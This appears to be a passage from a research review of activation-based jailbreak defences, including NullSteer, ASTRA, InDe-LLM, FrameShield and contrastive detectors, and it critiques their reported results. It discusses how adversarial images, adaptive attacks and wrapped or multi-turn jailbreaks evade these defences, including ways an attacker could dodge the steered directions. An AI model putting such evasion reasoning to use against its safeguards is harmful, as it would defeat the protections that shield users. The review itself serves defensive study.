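Zhu and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4-13B, LLaVA-v1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B, steering one layer in each. They used PGD to make 16 adversarial images for fitting the defence and 30 for testing it, at three limits and with no limit. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with no defence, with ASTRA and with NullSteer:

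| Model | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.6 / 9.1 / 7.6 | 47.3 / 13.2 / 10.7 | 49.1 / 15.5 / 13.6 | 53.6 / 9.1 / 7.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 51.8 / 4.6 / 3.2 | 56.4 / 10.9 / 8.8 | 55.5 / 13.6 / 11.5 | 53.6 / 12.4 / 10.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.3 / 6.1 / 4.2 | 70.5 / 5.0 / 4.6 | 71.8 / 18.2 / 15.8 | 76.4 / 15.5 / 13.3 |

NullSteer has the lowest rate in all twelve cases, but never by more than 2.5 points, or about three prompts. The figures for ASTRA and the undefended models match those that Wang, Wang and Zhang published, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them. If so, part of the gap may come from different adversarial images or randomness in the models' answers. The evidence that NullSteer stops most of these attacks is much stronger than the evidence that it beats ASTRA.

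Both defences do worse when the harmful content is in the image, at least on Qwen2-VL. One test paired harmless questions with generated images containing harmful text. Attack success fell from 61.3% to 40.0% with ASTRA and 38.5% with NullSteer. The defences were fitted to optimised noise, which is less like what ordinary users upload than an image with text in it.

The utility scores below are again for no defence, ASTRA and NullSteer. MM-Vet asks open-ended questions about images, and MMBench asks multiple-choice ones.

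| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.4 / 20.6 / 21.1 | 35.9 / 35.8 / 36.3 | 87.6 / 87.6 / 87.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 32.6 / 30.6 / 31.2 | 72.9 / 73.2 / 73.6 | 98.0 / 98.8 / 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 49.1 / 48.7 / 49.0 | 78.0 / 78.7 / 78.8 | 73.6 / 74.0 / 74.5 |

NullSteer's largest loss is 1.4 points, for LLaVA on MM-Vet. In the ASTRA experiments, these tests had 100, 200 and 250 items, so most of the differences amount to one or two questions. ASTRA also preserves utility without any null-space constraint, so we can't tell from the scores how much the constraint contributes. The ablation study doesn't settle this either, because it removes terms from the objective but never removes P.

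### What eight benign samples can cover

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of benign activations used to estimate P. On MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1.5, the MM-Vet and MMBench scores rose slightly with sample size and levelled off once the sample reached about eight activations. They conclude that a moderate number of benign samples is enough.

The activations of both models have 5,120 dimensions, but eight samples span at most eight directions, so P removes at most eight. AlphaSteer treats about 1,638 of Llama's 4,096 directions as benign, and its utility score collapsed when Sheng and colleagues cut this to about 41. Eight samples can't cover the variation among benign image prompts unless almost all of it lies in eight directions.

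Zhu and colleagues didn't test why the scores level off, so the rest of this explanation is inference. The eight samples may mainly remove what benign activations share. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared average and an individual deviation of the same length, and that the average and all the deviations are at right angles to one another. Projecting out one sample removes half of the average's squared length, eight samples remove about 89%, and a hundred remove 99%. Utility would then level off after a handful of samples, even though the projection left each new prompt's own deviation intact.

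ASTRA subtracts an average, estimated from 21 photographs with the same question, before measuring how well an activation aligns with the harmful vector. Without this step, attack success on Qwen2-VL at 16/255 was 50.0% instead of 6.1%.

Real activations may also vary mostly along a few directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction carried over 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small text model, even after subtracting the average. The variance is less concentrated in larger models. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in models with about 5,000 dimensions.

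Even covering most of the variance wouldn't guarantee that benign behaviour is preserved, because models also use low-variance directions, as Wang, Ge and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that GPT-2's last layer had nearly all its variance in one or two directions, yet keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29.3 to 269.

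Utility may have held up partly because the malicious sample was small. Zhu and colleagues fitted A to 96 malicious activations, so AP responds to at most 96 directions, however many P keeps. If a benign prompt's deviation were spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, only about 2% of its squared length would lie in those 96. The true figure is probably higher, because benign and malicious prompts surely share some directions, but the regression may still be protecting benign prompts more than the projection does.

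The result shows that a larger benign sample brings no measurable gain on two sets of questions about images, but not that eight samples would protect coding, translation or long conversations. Running NullSteer without P, or measuring how much of a new benign activation lies inside the eight-dimensional subspace, would show how much the projection contributes. Such a small sample is also sensitive to mistakes, because one harmful prompt among the eight would put its whole activation inside the protected subspace.

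### An attacker who knows the defence

Zhu and colleagues also ran PGD against the defended model, assuming the attacker knows the steering vectors and their strength. They report this test for MiniGPT-4, and Wang, Wang and Zhang ran the same kind of test on ASTRA with all three models. The table gives percentage attack success at 64/255. Ordinary attacks use images optimised against the undefended model, and informed attacks use images optimised against the defended one.

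| Defence and model | No defence | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NullSteer, MiniGPT-4 | 49.1 | 13.6 | 19.3 |
| ASTRA, MiniGPT-4 | 49.1 | 15.5 | 24.6 |
| ASTRA, LLaVA-v1.5 | 55.5 | 13.6 | 32.7 |
| ASTRA, Qwen2-VL | 71.8 | 18.2 | 59.1 |

An attacker who knew the defence succeeded on about six more of the 110 prompts against NullSteer, which still stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But this test used MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA held up best. On Qwen2-VL, an attacker who knew the defence regained most of the successes that ASTRA had prevented, and NullSteer could be similarly vulnerable there.

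This kind of defence cannot steer a harmful prompt whose activation lies inside the benign subspace. The activation's remainder is zero, so NullSteer leaves it unchanged for any choice of A and any steering strength. The same guarantee protects harmless prompts.

The subspace contains every linear combination of the sampled activations, including many that no harmless prompt would produce, so an activation inside it isn't necessarily benign. In the three-dimensional example, (80, −60, 0) is far from every harmless prompt's activation, but its remainder is zero. If the model gives a harmful answer from such a point, the defence does nothing to stop it.

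With only eight samples the benign subspace is tiny, but an attacker doesn't have to reach it, because NullSteer's push is also zero for any activation with no component along the 96 or fewer directions to which AP responds. Avoiding those directions requires meeting at most 96 conditions at one layer, and the attacker can adjust about 150,000 colour values. The limit on pixel changes makes this harder, and the activation must still lead to a harmful answer. PGD against the defended model favours such activations only indirectly, through the probability of a compliant reply. An attack that also minimised the length of APh would test more directly whether these activations exist.

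## Separating intent from its wrapping: InDe-LLM and ReDAct

AlphaSteer and NullSteer compute their push directly from the remainder, without deciding whether a prompt is harmful. Other researchers try to separate a harmful request from its wrapping, the story or code around it, so that a detector can examine one of them alone. InDe-LLM examines the request, and FrameShield, which uses a method called ReDAct, examines the wrapping.

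### InDe-LLM: discarding the wrapping

Wang and colleagues presented InDe-LLM at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2026. The defence projects out benign variation, then compares what remains with the model's own concept of harmfulness to decide whether to steer the model toward refusal.

The comparison matters because a remainder can be large for harmless reasons. Suppose the three-dimensional example had a fourth axis along which the sampled harmless prompts barely vary. A harmful request has a value of 3 on the quiet axis and 0 on the new one, while a harmless prompt on an unsampled topic has 0 and 3. Both remainders have length 3, so a detector that measures only length would flag both prompts. A detector that measures the component along the direction of harmfulness would give them 3 and 0. This helps only if unfamiliar harmless topics and harmful intent lie in different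 directions, and in the original example they shared an axis.

Wang and colleagues tested InDe-LLM on three models and ten attacks. They report that it outperformed the baselines by 27.2% to 43.5%, kept high utility on benign inputs and transferred well to unseen attacks. The size of the gain depends on whether these are percentage points or relative improvements. If a baseline stopped 50% of attacks, a gain of 27.2 points would raise that to about 77%, while a relative gain of 27.2% would raise it to about 64%.

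In their abstract, Wang and colleagues don't state:

- which benign prompts they use to estimate the subspace, how many, and where they put the cutoff;
- which layers and tokens the projection acts on;
- how they represent the concept of harmfulness;
- which baselines they compare with, and whether AlphaSteer is among them;
- which benign tests they ran, and whether these included harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

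The third item affects how to interpret the transfer result. If Wang and colleagues derived the concept of harmfulness from plain harmful questions, every wrapper would be new to the defence, and its success would be good evidence that intent survives the projection. If they derived it from jailbreaks, the strength of the evidence would depend on how much the unseen attacks differed from the ones they used.

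SENTINEL, a defence in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), has a similar aim but extracts the parts of the prompt that carry its intention. In its visualisations, extraction hardly moved harmless and borderline prompts. Jailbreaks separated from harmless prompts, but often overlapped with them under a comparison method without extraction. The paper's explanation is that the extracted parts bring a jailbreak back into the region where the model's refusal training works. The defence worked better when the extraction was more precise. This supports the idea of removing the wrapping, but doesn't show that a linear projection can do it.

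### ReDAct: learning to split a prompt in two

Farzam and colleagues treat a prompt as a combination of a goal (the task the user wants done) and a framing (how the user presents it). In their exam example, the goal is a cheating guide and the framing is a film script. The distinction comes from psychology research showing that people judge a treatment differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

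Farzam and colleagues model refusal as a weighted sum. The goal of a request determines its score on each of several considerations, and the framing determines the weight of each score. The language model complies if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a request scores 3 for usefulness and −5 for harm, and the threshold is 0. With weights of 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. A story that doubles the weight on usefulness and halves the weight on harm brings the total to 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the model complies. Only the framing has changed, so they look for the attack there. This account of how language models decide motivates their method, but it is an assumption, not a finding.

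Learning the split requires pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. GoalFrameBench is a dataset of such pairs. It starts from jailbreaks from PAIR and harmless requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 then wrote up to ten versions of each prompt with a new goal and up to ten with a new framing. A harmful goal and a harmless one can therefore share a framing. For example, the film-script consultant appears in one prompt with a character who breaks into an exam system, and in another with a character who protects creative work from piracy.

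This produced 5,286 prompts. Adding the bare goals, such as a plain request to describe how to hotwire a car, brought the total to 6,269. The dataset has 86,824 pairs of prompts that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing. Farzam and colleagues did not release the full corpus with their preprint, so others can't yet check how well GPT-4.1 kept the goal fixed while changing the framing, and vice versa.

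### The training objective

ReDAct is a small neural network that reads the activations at one layer of a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. One part of the network turns an activation h into a goal vector g, and another turns it into a framing vector f. Both vectors are shorter than h. A third part tries to rebuild h from g and f. Training minimises:

L = L_goal + L_framing + 0.5 L_orth + L_recon

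L_goal is a contrastive loss. For two prompts with the same goal, let s be the inner product of their goal vectors. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the inner products between the first prompt's goal vector and those of prompts with other goals. The loss for this pair is:

−log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …) ]

The loss is close to zero when the two prompts with the same goal are much more similar to each other than to the other prompts. The temperature τ, which Farzam and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. If s is 0.8 and the only other prompt scores 0.5, the loss is about 0.05. At a temperature of 1 it would be about 0.55, and training would keep pushing the two prompts together. L_framing does the same for framing vectors.

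L_recon is the squared distance between h and its rebuilt version, which discourages the network from discarding information. L_orth is the average of (gᵀf)², which is zero when the goal and framing vectors are at right angles.

Vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. If g is (x, 0) and f is (0, x), they are at right angles, but either one determines the other. Farzam and colleagues also add gradient reversal, in which a classifier is trained to recover the factor that a vector shouldn't contain, while the network is trained to make the classifier fail.

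They don't want to remove the overlap completely. Not every goal fits every framing, so some dependence between the two is natural, and they argue that this dependence may help later safety checks.

### What the guarantee covers

Farzam and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the goal vector g determines the goal G and the framing vector determines the framing. Formally, I(G; g) = H(G), so knowing g removes all uncertainty about G. The proof requires unlimited data, a temperature that shrinks to zero, positive weights on L_orth and L_recon, a sufficiently flexible decoder, and training that reaches the best possible solution. In practice, the data are finite, the temperature is 0.1, and training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

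Even under these conditions, the result doesn't show that the two vectors are separate. It rules out missing information, but a goal vector that also recorded the whole framing would still satisfy the equation. If the activation determines both factors, copying it into both vectors would also satisfy the equation.

They also prove that the average of (gᵀf)² is at most the total loss divided by the weight on L_orth, or twice the loss here. If the vectors have length 1, (gᵀf)² can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is useful only when the total loss is below 0.5. The weakness of right angles described above also applies to this bound.

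A further result is that the pairs preserve all the information about how common each goal and framing is, provided there are finitely many goals and framings and each appears in at least one suitable pair. GoalFrameBench meets the second condition by design. The pairs are therefore a reasonable basis for learning, but the result does not establish what the network learns from them.

The measured separation is only partial. On Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variance in the goal vectors and the framing explained 18%. For the framing vectors, the framing explained 22% and the goal 18%, so they depended on the goal almost as much as on the framing. For Mistral-7B, the paper's main text and appendix give different figures. In the main text, the framing explains 23% of the variance in the framing vectors and the goal 19%. In the appendix, the figures are 25% and 26%, which would mean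 that ReDAct had hardly separated the goal from the framing.

### FrameShield: reading the wrapping

FrameShield also looks for unusual framings by projecting out benign variation, but from the framing vector instead of the whole activation. It computes the eigenvectors of the covariance of the framing vectors from about 1,200 benign GoalFrameBench prompts and drops the leading ones, which together hold 80% of the variance. It then rescales the components along the remaining eigenvectors so that each has a standard deviation of 1 on benign prompts. The anomaly score is the sum of the squares of these components.

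If benign framing vectors follow a normal distribution, these scores follow a chi-squared distribution. FrameShield uses this distribution to set its threshold at the score that 5% of benign prompts should exceed. With 100 remaining directions, benign prompts would score 100 on average, and the threshold would be about 124.

One version, FrameShield-Last, uses the model's final layer. The other, FrameShield-Crit, uses whichever layer in the second half of the model best separates 125 benign prompts from 125 harmful ones. Training ReDAct for Llama-3-8B took about 4 hours per layer on one high-end GPU, or 128 hours for all 32 layers, far longer than fitting AlphaSteer.

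Farzam and colleagues mainly compare their method with JBShield, which looks for activation patterns associated with toxic content and with jailbreaks. The table gives accuracy on GoalFrameBench in per cent. For the last column, the benign reference sample contained none of the goal categories in the test, such as fraud or misinformation.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit | FrameShield-Crit, new goal categories |
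|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75 | 82 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73 | 58 | 80 | 72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 67 | 81 | 73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63 | 76 | 81 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 79 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59 | 66 | 74 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 79 | 94 | 65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 76 | 89 | 75 |

FrameShield-Crit beat JBShield on all eight models, but it was less accurate than the simpler version on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Farzam and colleagues attribute this to training that failed to converge at some layers.

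FrameShield-Last classified only 58% of prompts correctly on Llama-2-7B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 0.70. If half of the test prompts were harmful, then the detector caught nearly every attack but also flagged about 80% of benign prompts, far more than the 5% that the threshold should allow. The bell-curve assumption apparently fails badly on this model.

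Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalise to new goals because it relies on framing. Three of the eight models did better on new goal categories, but Vicuna-13B fell by 22 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 29. A framing vector with no information about the goal shouldn't produce drops this large. The test was also fairly lenient, because the researchers describe withholding the categories only from the reference sample, not from ReDAct's training.

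GoalFrameBench gives another reason to doubt that FrameShield relies only on the wrapping. The benchmark's benign prompts were made by putting harmless goals into the framings of harmful prompts. If the framing vector encoded only framing, a jailbreak and its harmless counterpart would have nearly the same vector, and no detector could use it to separate them. FrameShield's success therefore probably depends on traces of the goal in the framing vector, or on differences in how GPT-4.1 wrote the harmful and harmless versions.

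Farzam and colleagues also tested detectors on the original PAIR jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, FrameShield-Last had 96% accuracy, compared with 77% for JBShield and 60% for Llama Guard. But FrameShield can't have been tested on the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the other two. Accuracy counts harmless prompts that the detector correctly lets through and F1 doesn't, so the two figures together limit what share of the prompts were harmful. FrameShield's F1 of 0.86 is possible with 96% accuracy only if fewer than a fifth of its test prompts were harmful, while the other two detectors' figures are possible only if more than half were. A detector that flagged nothing would have been over 80% accurate on FrameShield's mix, so the GoalFrameBench results are better evidence of FrameShield's advantage.

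### How the two approaches should differ

Discarding the wrapping and reading it lead to different mistakes. The table shows what each approach should do if its assumptions hold, which neither group has tested case by case:

| Prompt | Discard the wrapping | Read the wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | flags it | lets it through, because the framing is ordinary |
| Harmful request in a common framing | flags it if the intent survives the projection | lets it through if many benign prompts use the framing |
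| Harmful request in a strange framing | flags it if the remainder still points toward harmfulness | flags it |
| Harmless request in a strange framing | lets it through | flags it |

A detector that relies on the wrapping can miss plain harmful requests, but this matters little because refusal training handles most of them. A bigger problem is that it can flag harmless requests with strange framings. A novelist with an elaborate premise and an attacker who copies it use the same framing and differ only in their goal. Such a detector could still catch an attack whose intent lies inside the benign subspace, if the wrapping is unusual.

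### A projection learned from both kinds of prompt

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) measured how unfamiliar benign prompts affect JailDAM, a detector for vision-language models that trains only on benign data. In JailDAM's original test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. That share fell to 57% when the test included unfamiliar kinds of benign data, such as questions about medical images, although JailDAM still caught 95% of attacks.

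Their alternative, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), learns a projection from both benign and malicious prompts. It lies between InDe-LLM and FrameShield because the network keeps whatever helps separate the examples, whether that is the intent or the wrapping.

RCS first chooses a layer using pairs of benign and malicious prompts that are almost identical in wording, so differences in topic or style can't account for the separation. The best layers were in the middle of the models. A small network then reduces the last-token activation from about 4,000 numbers to 256. Its loss is αL_dataset + βL_sep, where:

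- L_dataset adds up the distances between prompts from the same dataset, plus a penalty of max(0, m_d − distance) for each pair from different datasets. It pulls each dataset into a cluster and pushes different datasets at least m_d apart.
- L_sep is max(0, m_s − D), where D is the distance between the average benign prompt and the average malicious one. It pushes these averages at least m_s apart.

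The separation term works best with about five times the weight of the dataset term, and removing either one makes detection markedly worse. The dataset term, L_dataset, keeps several kinds of benign prompt as distinct clusters in RCS, whereas AlphaSteer's null-space projection is meant to reduce all benign prompts to nearly zero.

The detector then scores a prompt by how much closer it is to malicious examples than to benign ones. One version, KCD, takes the distance to the 50th-nearest benign example and subtracts the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious one. The other, MCD, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each dataset and compares the distances to the nearest benign and nearest malicious distributions, measured relative to each distribution's spread. Suppose an unfamiliar harmless prompt is 10 units from the benign examples and 11 from the malicious ones. A detector that uses only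 benign examples would probably flag it for being 10 units away. The contrastive score is 10 − 11 = −1, so a threshold of 0 would narrowly let it through.

The test data mixed text and images, and half of the prompts were benign. For one large jailbreak collection, the researchers trained on two attack families and tested on a third. On LLaVA-v1.6-7B, MCD reached an area under the ROC curve of 98.6%, compared with 90.1% for HiddenDetect, the best competing method that uses the model's activations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 98.1% and 79.9%.

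The malicious examples account for much of the improvement. The researchers added a second network, trained on malicious data, to JailDAM and used the difference between the two networks' errors as the score. This raised JailDAM's area under the curve from 78.9% to 91.5%, even though it had no access to the protected model's activations.

The learned projection also beat both the raw activations and principal components. That result does not bear directly on InDe-LLM, because principal components normally keep the directions in which prompts vary most, whereas a benign-invariant projection discards them.

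RCS still raises many false alarms. At the thresholds the researchers chose, KCD and MCD flagged between 10% and 25% of benign prompts on the two models. The researchers suggest that a developer could set a stricter threshold to keep false alarms below 1%, and expect detection to stay high because the area under the curve is so large. But a large area doesn't guarantee this, since in the worst case a detector with an area of 98.6% could catch no attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Results also varied noticeably between training runs, which the researchers attribute to fitting about a million parameters to only 2,000 examples.

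Training on malicious prompts also limits what RCS can recognise. Both versions failed to detect multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker starts with innocent-looking requests and gradually makes them more harmful, when the training data contained none. Adding 5 to 10 examples to the training data greatly improved detection and had little effect on results in the original tests. A defender can therefore adapt RCS quickly, but only after finding a few examples of the new attack.

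## Whether harmful intent lies outside benign variation

Projection defences can only work if harmful prompts still differ from harmless ones after the defender has removed benign variation. Researchers have mostly tested the easier question of whether a detector can separate the two using the full activation. Such detectors do very well on plain requests but often do badly when the style of the prompts changes.

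### Separating plain requests

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a direction along which harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The main tests used 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families, each with a base model, a chat model trained to follow instructions, and a version of the chat model with its refusal direction removed. For each model, Llorente-Saguer took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The fitting procedure started with the difference between the two groups' mean activations, then rotated this direction so that the harmful prompt scored higher in as many harmful-harmless pairs as possible.

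The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The fitted directions averaged an area of 0.982 on new prompts.

The area summarises performance over all thresholds, but a defender has to choose one. Llorente-Saguer therefore also set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and found that it caught 79.7% of harmful ones. If a service received a million harmless prompts and a thousand harmful ones a day, this detector would catch about 800 of the harmful prompts and flag 10,000 harmless ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

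Detectors with similar areas can differ a lot on the second measure:

| Detector | Area under the curve | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction, 12 models | 0.982 | 80% |
| Mean difference, 12 models | 0.975 | 71% |
| Fitted direction, last token of the formatted prompt, 4 chat models | 0.993 | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
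| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30% |

The last three are separate language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that classify text, and two of them beat the fitted directions. The percentages are imprecise because the test set had only 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring ones. For one model, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful prompts caught ran from 46% to 84%.

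Removing refusal from the chat models hardly affected detection. The area under the curve changed by at most 0.007 in the results for each model, though the abstract gives 0.003. Detection also worked in the base models, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests doesn't depend on safety training. A detector could therefore spot a harmful request even in a model that would answer it.

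The directions also worked on harmful requests from two other collections, with areas under the curve of about 0.96. Against XSTest's safe questions, the average areas were 0.975 or higher. But every prompt was a single, cleanly written English request. Llorente-Saguer did not test jailbreaks and names adversarial prompts as the method's most likely weakness.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

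Llorente-Saguer read the activations of the four chat models in two ways. One used the last token of the formatted prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. The other took the highest value that each number in the activation reached at any token in the prompt. At the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). Each direction still worked on activations read the other way, with average areas of 0.98 and 0.94.

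Two directions at a large angle to each other can both be good detectors, because detection depends on the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts relative to the spread of scores. Suppose the averages are 10 apart along one direction, where scores have a standard deviation of 3. The gap is then 3.3 standard deviations. Along a direction 73 degrees away, the averages are only 2.9 apart, but if scores there have a standard deviation of 0.9, the gap is still 3.2 standard deviations. A direction that detects harmful prompts is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each method finds a direction specific to how it reads the activations.

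When Llorente-Saguer projected out the refusal direction, detection based on the highest values across tokens was essentially unchanged. This is mildly encouraging for the projection defences, because removing one informative direction does not necessarily remove all the evidence of harmful intent.

Removing the harm direction itself reduced detection much more. Llorente-Saguer projected out the mean difference, fitted a new direction to what remained, and got an average area of only 0.60 with the highest values and 0.78 with the last token. Most of the signal therefore seems to lie near a single direction for each way of reading the activations. The test may exaggerate this, because removing the mean difference makes the averages of the two training groups identical, and 100 examples of each kind may be too few to find subtler differences. But if the signal is this concentrated, a projection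 that removed that direction would remove most of the signal.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) also found a concentrated signal, with the weight vectors of a set of linear classifiers for harmful content pointing in nearly the same direction. The researchers then removed the directions that the classifiers used and trained a new set. At every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 84% of the variance in the new weight vectors too. Classifiers fitted to noise would probably not have agreed so closely, so a second direction may also carry information about harm.

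The difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. They found the same kind of structure in five model families. Late layers therefore most clearly distinguish a prompt that lacks harmfulness from one that only lacks refusal, but AlphaSteer steers the middle layers.

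### What remains after a jailbreak

Jailbreaks can suppress refusal without removing every sign of harm from the model's activations. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by tracing the refusal direction back to individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens. The study compared harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. Only 2% to 3% of about 10,000 attack prompts succeeded, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

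Some heads, mostly in early layers, responded to the plain harmful requests but much less to the jailbreaks. Suppressing eight of these heads raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to over 95%. Other heads, in the middle layers, responded even more strongly to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The refusal direction stayed substantially active in those layers even though the model complied. When Yin and colleagues removed these heads, the activity in the middle layers fell sharply.

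The last-token activation can therefore look less harmful overall while some of its parts still respond to the attack. It is less clear what in the attack they respond to, because Yin and colleagues also found that the middle-layer heads respond strongly to the words of the attack template. A harmless request in the same template might activate these heads too, but the comparison didn't test this because its harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. The AlphaSteer tests also included no harmless requests in jailbreak formats.

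Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a small classifier on the last-token activation at each layer. The best classifiers separated harmful from benign prompts with up to 99% accuracy, including cases where the model went on to answer the harmful prompt. The signal often appeared in the middle layers and weakened later. Their illustration of the training data pairs a question about manufacturing illegal drugs with one about grilling salmon, so at least some harmful and benign examples share the same form. They claim only that the classifiers can separate the prompts, not that the model uses the same features to write its answer.

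Evidence of harm can also appear once the model starts to answer. When Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response, persona attacks (DAN) and rewritten requests (PAIR) grouped with plain harmful requests on both the harmfulness and refusal axes. CodeAttack, which had looked almost benign while the model read the prompt, moved to a separate area with moderate values on both axes. By then, however, the model is writing harmful text, and the activations may reflect that text rather than the intent in the prompt. This signal could help a defence that monitors the answer, but not one that reads only the end of the prompt.

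None of these experiments removed benign variation first. They make it more plausible that a wrapped jailbreak leaves some trace, but they don't show where that trace lies relative to the benign subspace.

### Probes that learn the form of a request

Probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, can score almost perfectly on data similar to their training data and still fail on new data, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on last-token activations, using Alpaca for the harmless prompts and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions for the harmful ones, then tested them on other datasets. The table gives the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly for two sizes of Llama 3.1. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones.

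| Model | Harmful training data | Held-out part of the same data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An accuracy of 0.4% is far below chance. The probe classified almost every AdvBench prompt as harmless, as it did with Dolly. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions, so a probe could do well on its training data by classifying instructions as harmless. Using the larger model didn't help, and probes on the first and middle layers failed in much the same way as those on the last.

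Wang, Wei and colleagues then ran three checks on what the probes had learned:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences in the text. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original data, and usually more than 95%. The datasets were therefore easy to separate by wording alone, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording.
- They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 21% to 37% of the new versions of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded these versions to change their instructional style, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%.
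- They tested the probes on XSTest's safe questions and found that the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

The second check is the strongest evidence that probes learn form, because they flagged prompts that had nothing harmful left in them. Final punctuation may explain some of the effect. Llorente-Saguer noticed that all AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and almost no Alpaca instructions do, and that a classifier using only the final punctuation mark separates them with an area under the curve above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting, but Wang, Wei and colleagues don't mention doing so. Punctuation can't be the whole explanation, because HarmBench prompts don't end in full stops and the probes failed on their harmless versions too.

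The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Area under the curve measures only whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones, so it stays high even if all the scores in a new dataset shift together, whereas accuracy at a fixed threshold can fall sharply. Llorente-Saguer also fitted and tested on collections of short, direct harmful requests, while Wang, Wei and colleagues changed the kind of request. A deployed detector faces both problems because it needs a threshold and has no control over what attackers write.

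The failure also doesn't mean models lack the relevant information. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the three models whether a prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly. Adding the question changes the activations, though, so a model may be able to answer it without representing harm clearly at the end of an ordinary prompt.

A projection defence fits its projection to harmless prompts only, so that step can't pick up the style of a particular harmful dataset. If the harmless sample contains many kinds of phrasing, the projection may also remove the style differences that misled the probes. But AlphaSteer's regression learns from malicious prompts, so, like a probe, it can pick up any style in them that the harmless sample lacks.

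### Harmless prompts near the boundary

The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* shows how much the choice of harmless prompts can matter, because it does worse on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts than on routine requests. The researchers applied the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to get a probability for each possible next token. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The score was the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy fell, or rose for Gemma.

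The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The table gives the average area under the curve when the researchers compared them with two sets of routine harmless prompts and with the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench:

| Model | Routine prompts | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

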